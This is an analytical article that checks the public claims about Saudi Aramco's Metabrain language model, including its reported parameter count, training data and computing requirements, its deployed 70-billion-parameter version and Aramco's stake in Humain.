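# Saudi Aramco's Metabrain: checking the claims made for an oil company's generative AI model

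## What Aramco announced in March 2024

Saudi Aramco presented its large language model Metabrain (which it spells aramcoMETABRAIN) on 4 March 2024 at LEAP, a yearly technology conference in Riyadh. Press reports that week said the model had 250 billion parameters and that Aramco had trained it on 90 years of company records. Outsiders cannot use the model, so they have to judge it by speeches, press releases and news reports, which contradict one another on several points.

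Aramco, based in Dhahran in eastern Saudi Arabia, finds, pumps and processes oil and gas. The Saudi state controls it and has sold only small portions of its shares on the stock exchange. Walt (2024), in the Fortune report *Energy giant Saudi Aramco is betting on AI to thrive*, put Aramco's output at about 9 million barrels a day, some 9% of world consumption, and its revenue for the previous year at $440.8 billion. Walt counted Aramco among the few companies able to pay for an all-out push into AI.

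### How companies build a language model

A large language model is a neural network, a very long chain of simple arithmetic, that learns to predict the next piece of text, called a token. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word drilling note comes to roughly 400 tokens. Before training, the network produces noise. During training, it processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the numbers inside the network, called parameters, to make that token a little more likely. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters. After enough rounds, the network can continue almost any text, and some further training on questions and answers lets it answer an engineer's questions.

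Most companies that want a specialised model skip the expensive first stage and fine-tune a finished model instead. They train it further on a smaller, specialised set of data, which changes its parameters somewhat. Lu's (2026) survey of the field, *Large Language Models and Foundation Models for Petroleum Engineering*, gives the example of K2, a model for the earth sciences. Its Chinese developers took Meta's LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it further on 5.5 billion tokens of geoscience literature.

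Retrieval-augmented generation does not change the model's parameters. When someone asks a question, search software finds passages in the company's files that seem relevant and gives them to the model along with the question, and the model uses them to answer. An engineer could ask why a certain well lost pressure in 1987 and get an answer from the well file, even though the model had never trained on that file.

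A phrase like "based on 90 years of company data" could describe a model that Aramco trained from scratch, someone else's model with extra training on Aramco's reports, or a model connected to a good search engine for the archive. These methods differ greatly in cost and difficulty.

### Who said what

Ahmad Al-Khowaiter, Aramco's executive vice president for technology and innovation, announced the model. According to the brief published transcript, *Ahmad O. Al-Khowaiter talks tech at LEAP24* (Aramco, 2024), he said that Aramco had been bringing together computing and data, and that the model would serve as a "foundation engine for cognitive applications" in many parts of the industry. Amin Nasser, the chief executive, also discussed the model later that day. He spoke about productivity and risk, and named some uses in drilling and in forecasting fuel markets (Nasser, *LEAP24*, 2024). The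 term "industrial-grade" and the figure of 90 years of accumulated company data come from Aramco's press release (2024).

None of these texts gives the model's parameter count or the amount of text used to train it, and none mentions a larger version to come. Aramco's shorter video transcript of the keynote, *Amin Nasser stresses digital leadership in the energy sector at LEAP24* (2024), has no figures for the model either.

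The numbers first appeared in the press. *Aramco launches world’s first industrial AI model*, from the Gulf business news site AGBI, reported 250 billion parameters, 7 trillion "data points" and a plan for a version with 1 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Gulf News' *Saudi Aramco introduces world’s first industrial AI model* reported the same, as did Nadig (2024) on 7 March in *Saudi Aramco unveils industry’s first generative AI model*. *World's largest industrial LLM revealed!*, from the specialist newsletter Middle East AI News, gave the same three numbers but described the 7 trillion as tokens, and attributed all three numbers to Aramco in general. No report names a person who stated the numbers or a document that contains them.

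AGBI and Gulf News describe the training data in almost identical sentences. Both also quote Nasser on tasks that "used to consume hours", a point the published speech makes in different words. Either one report drew on the other or both drew on a third text, so the four sources do not count as four independent confirmations.

So the first statement of the 250 billion figure remains untraced. It probably came from Aramco all the same. A slide on the stage or a press briefing would explain how several outlets came to print the same numbers within days, though none of them mentions such a thing. Three months later Walt, after a two-day visit to the company's sites, printed the 250 billion as fact. Engineers in Dhahran also told Fortune that they would begin using the trillion-parameter version later in the year, which is the nearest thing to a direct source for that plan. (In February 2025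 Al-Khowaiter still described such a model as in development.)

Later sources repeat the reported figures without adding new evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a list of large models, estimated the computing power behind Metabrain from the reported parameters and data. Lu also repeats the 250 billion figure, which is a little odd because Lu writes in the same survey that general training happens on scales "that no single petroleum company can muster".

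### Where the reports diverged

Seven trillion tokens is a different claim from 7 trillion data points. Seven trillion tokens would be text, equivalent to more than 5 trillion English words, while a data point at an oil company may be a single pressure reading. Al-Khowaiter (2025), in *Remarks by Ahmad O. Al-Khowaiter at LEAP 2025*, said Aramco collects 10 billion data points a day. At that rate, it would gather 7 trillion in 700 days, far less than 90 years. "Tokens" fits the number better and is the standard unit for training data. Most likely, somebody replaced it with a less technical term.

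The reports also differ on whose data Aramco used to train the model. AGBI, Gulf News and Nadig all describe the data as the company's own. In September 2024 Al-Khowaiter also said the model was trained on "decades of proprietary Aramco data", but he didn't say that this was the only data used. Middle East AI News reports that Aramco used both public and internal data. This is more plausible, because a model needs a great deal of ordinary prose before it can hold a conversation, and well records contain little of it. Nasser also promised forecasts that would take geopolitics into account, and drilling reports contain little information about that.

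Other differences look like mistakes. AGBI and Gulf News wrote that Metabrain combined language models with quantum computing. Nothing in Aramco's speeches or press release supports this, and according to Walt, Aramco bought a quantum computer from the French firm Pasqal only in late May 2024, more than two months after the launch. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Aramco introduces first artificial intelligence model in the industrial sector* (2024) called the model "LPU", for language processing unit, which is a type of chip from the American company Groq. Aramco had recently formed a partnership with Groq, and the reporter seems to have confused the chip with the model. Asharq Al-Awsat's *LEAP 24 Investments in New Technologies, Cloud Computing, Data Centers* (2024), which drew on a statement from the conference organisers, described Metabrain as two products, "Metbrain" and "Aramco LLM".

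AGBI and Gulf News also quote Nasser as saying of the company's records, "This data gives us an edge". The sentence is not in his published speech, and the transcript attributes it to Al-Khowaiter. The misattribution is minor, but it shows that the reporting was careless, and the parameter count depends on the same reports.

### Aramco's case for its own model

The company's first argument is that its data gives it what Al-Khowaiter calls an "edge", because nobody else has the same records. Walt describes production histories for each well that go back more than eight decades. A general-purpose model from an American laboratory cannot have been trained on them. Such models were also unreliable on petroleum questions at the time. Lu cites a 2023 test by Ogundare and colleagues in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, answered conceptual questions surprisingly well but confidently gave made-up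 quantitative physics.

Nasser's second point was about risk. He said that with any major innovation "there are obvious risks", and that developing its own model let Aramco have the benefits while reducing them. He did not list the risks. Six months later, in *Remarks by Mr. Ahmad O. Khowaiter at the Global AI Summit 2024*, Al-Khowaiter (2024) named cybersecurity, given how sensitive the data is. A state oil company has good reason to keep its geological and plant records off another firm's servers.

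Nasser believed Metabrain could raise productivity and growth, and Al-Khowaiter wanted to put 90 years of expert knowledge "at the fingertips" of operators, technicians and engineers. In the 2025 speech, Al-Khowaiter added that Aramco had the subject experts a model needs to check whether its answers are true. He also found it encouraging that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, had just produced strong models at low cost, which he took as proof that ordinary enterprises could design AI for their own needs.

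This is a good case for a model that knows Aramco's records and runs on Aramco's machines, but a weaker one for training 250 billion parameters from scratch, because a company can also fine-tune an existing model and connect it to its archive without any documents leaving its premises. Aramco has used this cheaper approach elsewhere. JPT, the journal of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, reported on EnergyLLM, a separate language model that Aramco's American arm was developing with the society and the software firm i2k Connect. EnergyLLM is an adaptation of Meta's Llama 3, and according to Lu, its developers reported that it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on petroleum questions when experts graded the answers blind. The result supports Aramco's belief in specialised training, but it also suggests that such training doesn't require starting from scratch. Neither Nasser nor Al-Khowaiter explained in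 these speeches why Metabrain needed to.

### Was it the first?

The claim of a world first comes from official announcements around Aramco's March press release. The release itself does not call Metabrain the first of anything. Amlak's *LEAP 2024... Announcing new launches and $11.9 billion in tech investments* (2024) relays a list from the Saudi Press Agency, which credits Aramco with launching the world's first generative AI model in the industrial sector. TRENDS MENA's *Saudi Arabia sees over $11.9bn investments on Day 1 of LEAP 2024* (2024) gives a vaguer version from the communications ministry, that Metabrain "will create" such a model.

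Aramco's executives then repeated the claim, and the company later narrowed it. According to the text Aramco published with a video of his September 2024 speech, Al-Khowaiter called Metabrain "the first industrial large language model". The transcript now on the main corporate site says "the first energy industry Large Language Model", with a footnote saying that it was edited after publication "for clarity". The same thing happened to the February 2025 speech. A copy on the company's Singapore site still has "the world's first industrial Large Language Model", whereas the main site's version of Al-Khowaiter's remarks claims only the energy industry's first and omits the name Metabrain. A European page from Aramco refers to "its first industrial Large Language Model", which claims only a first for Aramco itself.

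The earlier models in Lu's survey explain why a careful editor might have wanted the change. PetroBERT, a language model for petroleum texts, dates from 2022, but a defender of Aramco could fairly exclude it because it is an encoder, built to analyse text rather than write it. K2 is harder to exclude because it does generate text, and its developers first posted it in June 2023, nine months before LEAP. But it came from universities, covers the earth sciences broadly and was not based on an oil company's operations. That leaves a narrow claim, that Metabrain was the first generative language model an energy company built for its own business. Lu's survey offers no clear counterexample; the comparable model from ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, had only finished its proof of concept by early 2025. A rival could have been using something similar privately without announcing it.

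Middle East AI News also reported a claim that Metabrain was the world's largest industrial language model. At 250 billion parameters, it would be much larger than K2 (7 billion) and ADNOC's model (70 billion), but the claim depends on the parameter count being accurate.

The newsletter called the scale "certainly impressive" and the vision and leadership behind the project "awesome", and praised Aramco for pursuing change across the whole business rather than testing small models on limited problems. This is one of the earliest outside assessments of Metabrain, but it assesses the project's ambition. The newsletter reported no test of the model and took the announced size as evidence of Aramco's commitment. It made one checkable prediction, that whatever happened, the project would yield case studies to shape the future of the oil and gas industry.

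| Claim | Source | To be checked |
|---|---|---|
| 250 billion parameters | Press reports, including AGBI and Middle East AI News; no named speaker | Whether Aramco had the data and computing power for it |
| 7 trillion tokens or "data points" | The same reports | How much of this could be company text |
| 90 years of company data | Aramco's press release | Whether the data shaped the parameters or the model looks it up |
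| A trillion-parameter version by the end of 2024 | Press reports; engineers quoted by Walt | Whether it went into use |
| Better well choices and higher productivity | Nasser | Whether anyone has published measured results |

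## Testing the reported size against data and computing power

The model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, can be estimated from the reported 250 billion parameters and 7 trillion tokens. Researchers count these operations in FLOP (floating-point operations). Nobody at Aramco has stated the total, but an estimate would help outsiders, who cannot inspect the model, check whether the company had enough computing power to train it. More public information is available about supercomputers than about models.

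### The calculation

When a network predicts a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about 4 more. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens, and for the reported Metabrain:

6 × 250 billion × 7 trillion = 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The rule matches an example in the European Commission's guidelines on AI models. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens.

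Some models use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token, and only these active parameters count toward training compute. If Metabrain used 50 billion of its 250 billion parameters per token, its training compute would drop to 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. No report mentions or rules out such a design.

At the full figure, Metabrain would have taken nearly three times as much compute to train as Falcon-180B, a model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon-180B. In April 2024, no downloadable model had taken more compute to train than Falcon-180B.

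### Why Epoch AI's estimate is not a second source

Epoch AI lists Metabrain at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, among 33 models that it puts at or above 10²⁵, including GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵. It labels the estimate "low-precision" and says it is based on the parameter count and the dataset size. Epoch AI did the multiplication above and rounded up, so its estimate is wrong if the reported numbers are wrong.

Epoch AI had more information about other models on the list. The developer of Inflection-2 stated its compute. Epoch AI estimated Grok-2's compute from training time and hardware, and Claude 3 Opus's from scores on public tests. The test-score method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tried it on models with known compute. Aramco has not published test scores or a training time for Metabrain, so neither method can be used for it.

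The margin over 10²⁵ is also tiny. A model with 250 billion parameters reaches that threshold at about 6.7 trillion tokens, and "7 trillion" could easily be a rounded 6.5. According to Epoch AI's *AI models* page, even the records marked "confident" in its wider database are accurate only to within a factor of three.

### The European threshold

The line at 10²⁵ FLOP comes from the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model above it carries "systemic risk", as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*. The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* lists the other duties: evaluating the model, reducing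 its risks, reporting incidents and securing it against attack.

A model that Aramco used only in-house in Saudi Arabia would escape all of this. The duties apply to models placed on the Union market, which, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), means supplying them there in the course of business. The Act has a wider term, "putting into service", that includes a company's own use of an AI system, but the definition in the copy of the Act on SpringLex (2024) limits this to own use in the Union. (Other parts of the Act can reach a system run abroad if people in the Union use its output. Those don't depend on training compute.)

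The answer could change if Aramco opened Metabrain to staff in Europe. The European Commission describes an exemption for purely internal processes, provided that they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a model deployed internally generally counts as placed on the market once the developer has built it into a working system, though it was writing mainly about the leading AI laboratories. On that view, Metabrain's exact size would matter, because the exemption might hold at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP but presumably not at 1.05 × 10²⁵.

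### Could Aramco have had 7 trillion tokens?

Seven trillion tokens is about 10 billion pages of 500 words each. Aramco's staff would have had to write about 320,000 pages every day for 90 years to produce that much, starting in the 1930s, before the company had found oil in commercial quantities.

Aramco may now produce far more text than its early decades suggest, much of it automatically, and developers sometimes train a model on the same text several times and count it each time. Storage would not have been an obstacle. As plain text, 7 trillion tokens take up around 30 terabytes, and Al-Khowaiter said in February 2025 that Aramco could store 1,500 petabytes, about 50,000 times as much. But an oil company fills most of such an archive with seismic recordings and instrument readings. Even a billion pages of usable documents, a generous guess, would supply less than a tenth of the tokens.

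The rest would have to be public text. Middle East AI News reported a mixture of public and internal data, and by late 2023 anyone could download trillions of tokens of cleaned-up web text. So the data claim is feasible if Aramco's own records made up a small share of the total.

If the 7 trillion were sensor readings instead, Aramco would have had more than enough of them. *Remarks by Ahmad O. Al-Khowaiter at LEAP 2026* lists wells, pipelines, refineries, terminals and laboratories as the sources of the company's daily data points. However, a network trained on pressures and temperatures does not learn to write, and Aramco later built a separate model, Plant Metabrain, for readings of this kind. Raw readings are also not equivalent to tokens in the compute formula. On this interpretation, the figure of 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Epoch AI's entry have no basis.

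### Did Aramco have the machines?

The usual chip for training large models in early 2024 was Nvidia's H100. It can perform almost 1,000 trillion operations a second at the precision that training requires, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so 400 trillion useful operations a second is a reasonable assumption. At that speed, 1,000 H100s would need about 300 days to reach 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 405 days at 300 trillion and 243 days at 500 trillion. To finish by 4 March 2024, Aramco would have had to start training on 1,000 H100s around May 2023, when they were very hard to buy.

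The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists two Aramco systems with H100s, both too small to have trained the model by its launch. The first entered the list in June 2024, and TOP500 gives 2024 as its year of installation. The entry does not state the number of chips, but its core count of 61,568 exactly fits 104 servers with four H100s each, or 416 chips in all. The same arithmetic gives 160 chips for the second system, which TOP500 first listed in November 2024. Even if the larger system had started work on 1 January 2024, it could have done less than a tenth of the training by the launch.

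Al-Khowaiter told Walt in June 2024 that Aramco was using "several thousand" Nvidia chips for its regular computing and had hundreds more on order. The chips in use are probably older ones in the Dammam 7 supercomputer. TOP500's *Dammam-7* entry lists Nvidia V100 chips, a 2020 installation date and a core count consistent with about 7,900 of those chips.

Dammam 7's listed peak of 55 petaflops (55,000 trillion operations a second) understates how fast it can train a language model, because the ranking measures high-precision arithmetic, which language models don't need. At the listed peak, training the reported model would have taken six years. But each of the machine's V100 chips, the type OpenAI used to train GPT-3, can do 125 trillion lower-precision operations a second. If each chip managed 50 trillion useful operations a second, all of Dammam 7 could have trained the model in ten months.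 Half that speed may be more realistic, because the ranking lists a rather slow connection between the servers. Training would then have taken twenty months, during which Aramco could not have used the machine for anything else.

The "two of the three largest supercomputers in this region" that Nasser mentioned at the launch are probably Dammam 7 and Ghawar-1, which dates from 2021. Ghawar-1 is of little use for training a large model, since TOP500's *Ghawar-1* entry lists ordinary AMD processors and no graphics chips.

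Aramco's newer AI equipment arrived too late to train the model it had already announced. In September 2024 Al-Khowaiter said that an Nvidia SuperPOD, a ready-made cluster of AI chips, was going live that week and would take Metabrain "to the next level". At the same event, Aramco signed a preliminary agreement with the chip maker Cerebras, which said it planned to equip Aramco's cloud business with its systems.

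Another supplier, SambaNova, a Californian company that makes AI chips and sells them in complete systems, says it was involved from the start. In City AM's *Powering Innovation*, an interview after the September 2024 summit, its chief executive, Rodrigo Liang, called Metabrain an internal model "100% powered by SambaNova" and said SambaNova had been in there "for over a year now". Marshall Choy, a senior vice president, told Arab News' *Startup of the Week* (2024) that SambaNova had developed the model jointly with Aramco and that it was "completely built on SambaNova infrastructure".

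Both men had systems to sell, and "powered" may refer to running the finished model. Still, Choy's "completely built" is the most direct public statement of Metabrain's origin, and it makes the count of Nvidia chips less decisive. Neither said how many SambaNova chips Aramco had. The company's fourth-generation chip performs 688 trillion operations a second, according to Joshi, in *SambaNova Releases Fourth-Gen Chip*, but was not due to reach customers' own sites until 2024. Aramco therefore probably began with an older one. Even with the newer chips running at 40% of their full speed, training the reported model would have taken about 2,500 of them in the six months before LEAP, or half as many over a full year.

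| Equipment | Available to Aramco | Useful operations per chip per second (assumed) | What 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dammam 7, about 7,900 V100s | From 2020 | 25–50 trillion | 10–20 months of the whole machine |
| First listed H100 system, about 416 chips | From 2024 | 400 trillion | Two years |
| SambaNova systems, number unknown | From 2023 at the latest | 275 trillion | About 2,500 chips for six months |
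| Nvidia SuperPOD, number unknown | From September 2024 | n/a | Too late for the launch |

The record of Aramco's equipment is incomplete, because owners choose whether to enter a machine in the TOP500 and Aramco could have rented chips elsewhere. Renting would fit poorly with its security concerns, but it could have trained the model on public text in a rented data centre and added its own documents in-house.

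### What the 250 billion could refer to

Three explanations could account for the reported size. All of them are inferences, because Aramco has not described how it built the model.

Aramco may have trained 250 billion parameters from scratch, and it could certainly have paid to do so. Rahman and colleagues put the cost of 10²³ FLOP at hundreds of thousands of dollars, so 10²⁵ would cost tens of millions, a small sum for a company with Aramco's revenue. People and machines are harder to find. Samta Kapoor, who leads AI work in the Americas for the consultancy EY, told Walt that building a language model from scratch takes "a lot of compute" and very highly qualified data scientists, who "are not easy to find". Kapoor was explaining what sets big oil companies apart from smaller ones, so the remark partly counts in Aramco's favour. Middle East AI News counted more than 80 AI professionals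 and data scientists at Aramco, which might be enough for such a project, although they were also working on forecasting and maintenance. But no known Aramco machine could comfortably have handled the training, and it would be odd for the company not to mention a training run on this scale in its speeches.

Further training of an existing model would have been far easier. K2, the geoscience model built on Meta's LLaMA, needed little computing because Meta had already trained LLaMA on about a trillion tokens. By the figures in Lu's survey, K2's extra training comes to 6 × 7 billion × 5.5 billion, or 2.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 could do in less than a week. Metabrain's reported size implies about 45,000 times as much compute.

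Even a much larger project would need a manageable amount of computing power. Training a 250-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of Aramco's own documents, equivalent to 150 million pages, would take 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which a hundred SambaNova chips could do in about two months. Training on this scale would also explain how the company's records could shape the model without amounting to 7 trillion tokens.

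The reported size counts against this explanation, because further training does not normally change a model's parameter count, and none of the widely used downloadable models had 250 billion parameters in early 2024. Falcon, one of the largest, had 180 billion. Aramco could have enlarged an existing model or licensed a private one, but nobody has reported either.

The remaining possibility is that someone added up the parameters of several models. SambaNova was selling such a combined product at the time. The Next Platform's *SambaNova Pits LLM Collective Against Monolithic AI Models* (2024), published five days before Metabrain's launch, described Samba-1, a collection of 54 existing models that SambaNova presented as one. Many were versions of Meta's Llama 2. A small program called the Conductor sends each question to the models best suited to answer it and leaves the others idle. SambaNova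 gave the total size as 1.3 trillion parameters, although each model was far smaller. Customers could train the individual models further on their own data.

Counted this way, three models of 70 billion parameters and three of 13 billion total 249 billion. The formula would then greatly overstate the computing power used, because it assumes that all 250 billion parameters processed all 7 trillion tokens. The token count might also be a sum across models, including text that Meta and others had used years before Aramco was involved. Aramco's plan for a trillion-parameter version within ten months also looks less extravagant if it meant adding models to a collection. SambaNova advertised "massive 1T parameter capabilities" to its customers that spring.

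The Next Platform's article does not mention Aramco, and nobody has said that Metabrain was a collection. But a combined total for several existing models, some trained further on company documents, fits the supplier, the dates and the round numbers better than the alternatives. It would also be consistent with Al-Khowaiter's statement in 2025 that a 70-billion-parameter model was serving the business. Training from scratch looks the least likely of the three, though a large unlisted order of chips would make it plausible again.

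Aramco could settle the question by publishing a model card, the short technical description that many developers release with a model, and could do so without revealing any geological data. The card would need to name any existing models Metabrain was built from and give the number of parameters active on each token, the number of training tokens from public and company sources, the type and number of chips, and the hours they ran.

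## Which versions were put to use

In early 2025, Aramco confirmed using a version of Metabrain with 70 billion parameters, just over a quarter of the reported 250 billion. This is the largest version it is known to have confirmed using. Since then, a newsletter has twice described a trillion-parameter version as in use, without naming a source.

### From 250 billion to 70 billion

When the model launched in March 2024, AGBI reported that the trillion-parameter version would follow by the end of the year. In June, the engineers Walt met in Dhahran still expected to start using it within months. In September, Al-Khowaiter announced the new Nvidia cluster for the model but did not mention a trillion parameters.

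Nasser gave the first known parameter count from a named Aramco executive on 21 January 2025, during a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to Digital Watch's transcript, *Industries in the Intelligent Age / DAVOS 2025* (2025), he said that Aramco was training its people with Metabrain, that the model used "about 70 billion parameters", and that a trillion-parameter model was in development. *Aramco develops AI model to redefine the future of energy* (Ismail, 2025) gave the figure as seven billion, citing the news service Asharq Business.

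"Seven" was almost certainly a slip for 70. The transcript is rough (it turns Nvidia into "Vidya"), so it would not settle the matter alone, but Al-Khowaiter also gave 70 billion the following month, in a speech that Aramco published. Asia Business Outlook's *AI's Transformative Impact on the Energy Industry* also gives about 70 billion, but it follows Nasser's remarks so closely that it adds little evidence.

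Al-Khowaiter said that the 70-billion-parameter model was "serving our business" and that the trillion-parameter model was still in development, so Aramco had missed its end-of-2024 target. Neither he nor Nasser explained what had happened to the 250-billion-parameter model. Middle East AI News (2025) reported the speech but omitted the 70-billion figure and repeated the older one, so its readers would not have learned that the version in use was much smaller.

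Aramco may have trained a 250-billion-parameter model and then found it too expensive for daily work. If the 250 billion was a combined total for several models, the 70-billion-parameter one could have been the largest of them. Seventy billion is a standard size in Meta's Llama series, and JPT's *Curiosity Meets Comprehension* reports that EnergyLLM, a fine-tuned Llama, comes in sizes up to 70 billion. It is therefore reasonable to guess that Metabrain is a fine-tuned Llama too. However, other developers have picked similar sizes, and Al-Khowaiter said Aramco had always believed in "developing our own models with our own data".

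### Why a company might serve a smaller model

A model generates an answer one token at a time, and any of its parameters may be needed for the next token, so the chips have to keep all of them in fast memory. Each parameter normally takes two bytes. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so two of them can just about hold a model with 70 billion parameters.

| Parameters | Memory at two bytes each | H100 chips needed to hold it | Operations per token, if all parameters are active |
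|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 | 140 billion |
| 250 billion | 500 GB | 7 | 500 billion |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 25 | 2 trillion |

The chips also need room for the text of each conversation. A company can store the parameters less precisely, at one byte each or less, which saves at least half the memory but usually reduces accuracy slightly.

The arithmetic needed for an answer depends mostly on the number of active parameters, at about two operations per parameter per token. A dense trillion-parameter model, which uses all its parameters for every token, would need about 14 times as much arithmetic per answer as a dense 70-billion-parameter model. A trillion-parameter model that used only 50 billion per token would need less than the 70-billion-parameter model, though it would still take up 2,000 GB.

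Most questions at an oil company probably don't justify the higher cost, especially if the model can look up the relevant documents. According to JPT, John Boden of i2k Connect, which trained EnergyLLM, thought two versions likely suited the energy industry best. One has 8 billion parameters and runs on a laptop, and the other has 70 billion and runs on a server with graphics chips. Boden was describing his own product, but he had tried sizes from 1 billion upwards, and his larger choice is the same size as the Metabrain that Aramco was using.

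### The trillion-parameter version

Some time after the February 2025 speech, Middle East AI News' *Aramco's AI push drives $4 billion in technology impact* described the trillion-parameter Metabrain as "now used across the entire enterprise". The same outlet's *Aramco income hits $105B as AI & tech delivers $5.3B in value*, on the company's 2025 results, repeated the claim in nearly the same words. Both articles include it in a closing background paragraph without citing a source, and both carry a note that AI helped to write them.

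The newsletter has followed Metabrain since its launch and may have heard something privately. More likely, somebody (or the AI) merged two true statements, that Aramco was using Metabrain and that the company was developing a trillion-parameter version.

No known statement from Aramco confirms or contradicts the claim. AramcoLife (2025), the company's news site, reported that Al-Khowaiter told the Adopt AI conference in Paris in late 2025 that Aramco used its industrial language model "in our day-to-day business". In early September, Waters's *Aramco and AI* covered LEAP 2026, where Al-Khowaiter said that tens of thousands of employees used the company's "in-house large language models" and that these handled millions of requests a day. He did not name Metabrain or say how large the models were. He spent a third of the speech on scale, by which he meant spreading AI across a whole company.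 If Aramco had finished the trillion-parameter model it had been promising for two years, the speech would have been an obvious place to mention it.

| Date | Version | Reported status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 250 billion | Launched | AGBI and other press reports |
| March 2024 | 1 trillion | Planned for the end of 2024 | AGBI and other press reports |
| June 2024 | 1 trillion | Due to enter use later that year | Engineers quoted by Walt |
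| January 2025 | About 70 billion | In use for training staff | Nasser, in the Digital Watch transcript |
| February 2025 | 70 billion | Serving the business | Al-Khowaiter |
| February 2025 | 1 trillion | In development | Al-Khowaiter |
| After February 2025 | 1 trillion | In use across the company | Middle East AI News, no source given |
| 2026 | 1 trillion | In use across the company | Middle East AI News, no source given |
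| By September 2026 | Not stated | Tens of thousands of users | Al-Khowaiter |

### What a trillion parameters would take

Training a dense trillion-parameter model on the same 7 trillion tokens would take 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by the formula used for the 250-billion-parameter model. Developers now often train on more text, and 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Aramco has much more AI equipment than it had at the launch. In Aramco's *Annual Report 2025*, chief financial officer Ziad Al Murshed wrote that the company had increased its AI computing capacity tenfold in a year. Middle East AI News reported a new total of over 570 petaflops at half precision, the two-byte format in which language models usually run.

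That is equivalent to about 576 H100 chips, a modest amount for training large models. The two Aramco systems in the TOP500 ranking appear to have 416 and 160 H100s, which also add up to 576. The match could be a coincidence, because the ranking listed both machines in 2024 and the tenfold rise came in 2025. But a new machine can take months to go from benchmark test to daily work, so the reported total may be these two systems.

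Equipment rated at 570 petaflops, running at 40% of its peak, would need almost six years to train the dense trillion-parameter model on 7 trillion tokens, and nearly 17 years on 20 trillion. Even the model reported in March 2024 would take about a year and a half. The 570-petaflop total apparently leaves out the older Dammam 7 supercomputer, whose chips would come to nearly 990 petaflops at the same precision. If Dammam 7 were added and worked at the optimistic end of its range, the run on 7 trillion tokens would still take more than two years and fully occupy both sets of machines.

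Aramco almost certainly hasn't trained a dense trillion-parameter model on the machines it is known to own. A model that used only 50 billion of its trillion parameters for each token would be far easier to train, taking about three and a half months for 7 trillion tokens. Aramco could also start from someone else's model, such as Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which anyone has been able to download since July 2025. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token. In theory, Aramco's newer chips could train it further on 100 billion tokens of company documents in about a day, though a real project would be slower. Nobody has reported that Aramco did this.

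Serving a dense model of that size would also be hard. If "millions of requests a day" means 3 million, each with 2,000 tokens of question, documents and answer, a 70-billion-parameter model would use about 4% of the newer machines' usable capacity. A dense trillion-parameter model would use about 60% if the requests arrived evenly around the clock, and it could not keep up if most came during office hours.

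### Whether size is still a useful target

In a February 2025 speech, Al-Khowaiter listed computing power among the things a company needs for AI, but added that after DeepSeek's success it was "maybe not as much as we thought before". DeepSeek's V3 model had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion for each token, which helped keep its training cheap. It was trained on about 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual formula its training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the figure for the reported Metabrain. Yet in the same speech Al-Khowaiter was "excited" to have a trillion-parameter model in development. The two remarks are compatible if that model was also meant to use only a small share of its parameters for each token, but he didn't describe its design.

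He also argued that cheaper training would increase the total demand for computing, because more people could afford to use the models. Aramco's spending fits this view. In his message, Al Murshed links the tenfold increase to real-time advisory systems and analytics across the company's operations, and does not mention training a larger language model.

Abu Dhabi's ADNOC also chose the smaller size for its model, ENERGYai, which has 70 billion parameters. A larger model can still hold more knowledge that is rarely needed, and a company can use its answers to train a smaller, cheaper one. But the parameter count has become a poor measure of achievement. In March 2024, a trillion parameters would have put Aramco among a handful of developers. Now any company with enough memory can download a model of that size in an afternoon. Comparing Metabrain's answers with those of a good general model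 would be far more informative than counting its parameters.

### The Humain purchase

Aramco has meanwhile bought 49% of Humain, another AI developer, which the Saudi sovereign wealth fund (PIF) launched in May 2025. Humain builds data centres and has its own Arabic language model, ALLAM. In October 2025, Aramco and the fund signed a preliminary agreement under which both would contribute "AI assets, capabilities and talent" (PIF, 2025). Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) reported the completed purchase on 1 November 2026. Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, as well as AI and digital assets, and the fund keeps 51%.

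It is not publicly known whether Metabrain or its team was among those assets. When the owners signed the preliminary agreement, Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN* named the subsidiary Aramco Digital and its Groq computing infrastructure as relevant assets. Metabrain seems to belong to the parent company. Walt credited "the oil company" with Metabrain and Aramco Digital with a different product, an operating system called Nour OS. Al-Khowaiter still called the language models "in-house" at LEAP 2026, but the purchase had not yet closed.

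In its announcement, however, PIF spoke of combining the two sides' AI programmes, which could well include a language model. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, used to run Aramco Digital and presumably knows many of the people involved. Some of them could have moved to Humain even if the model did not.

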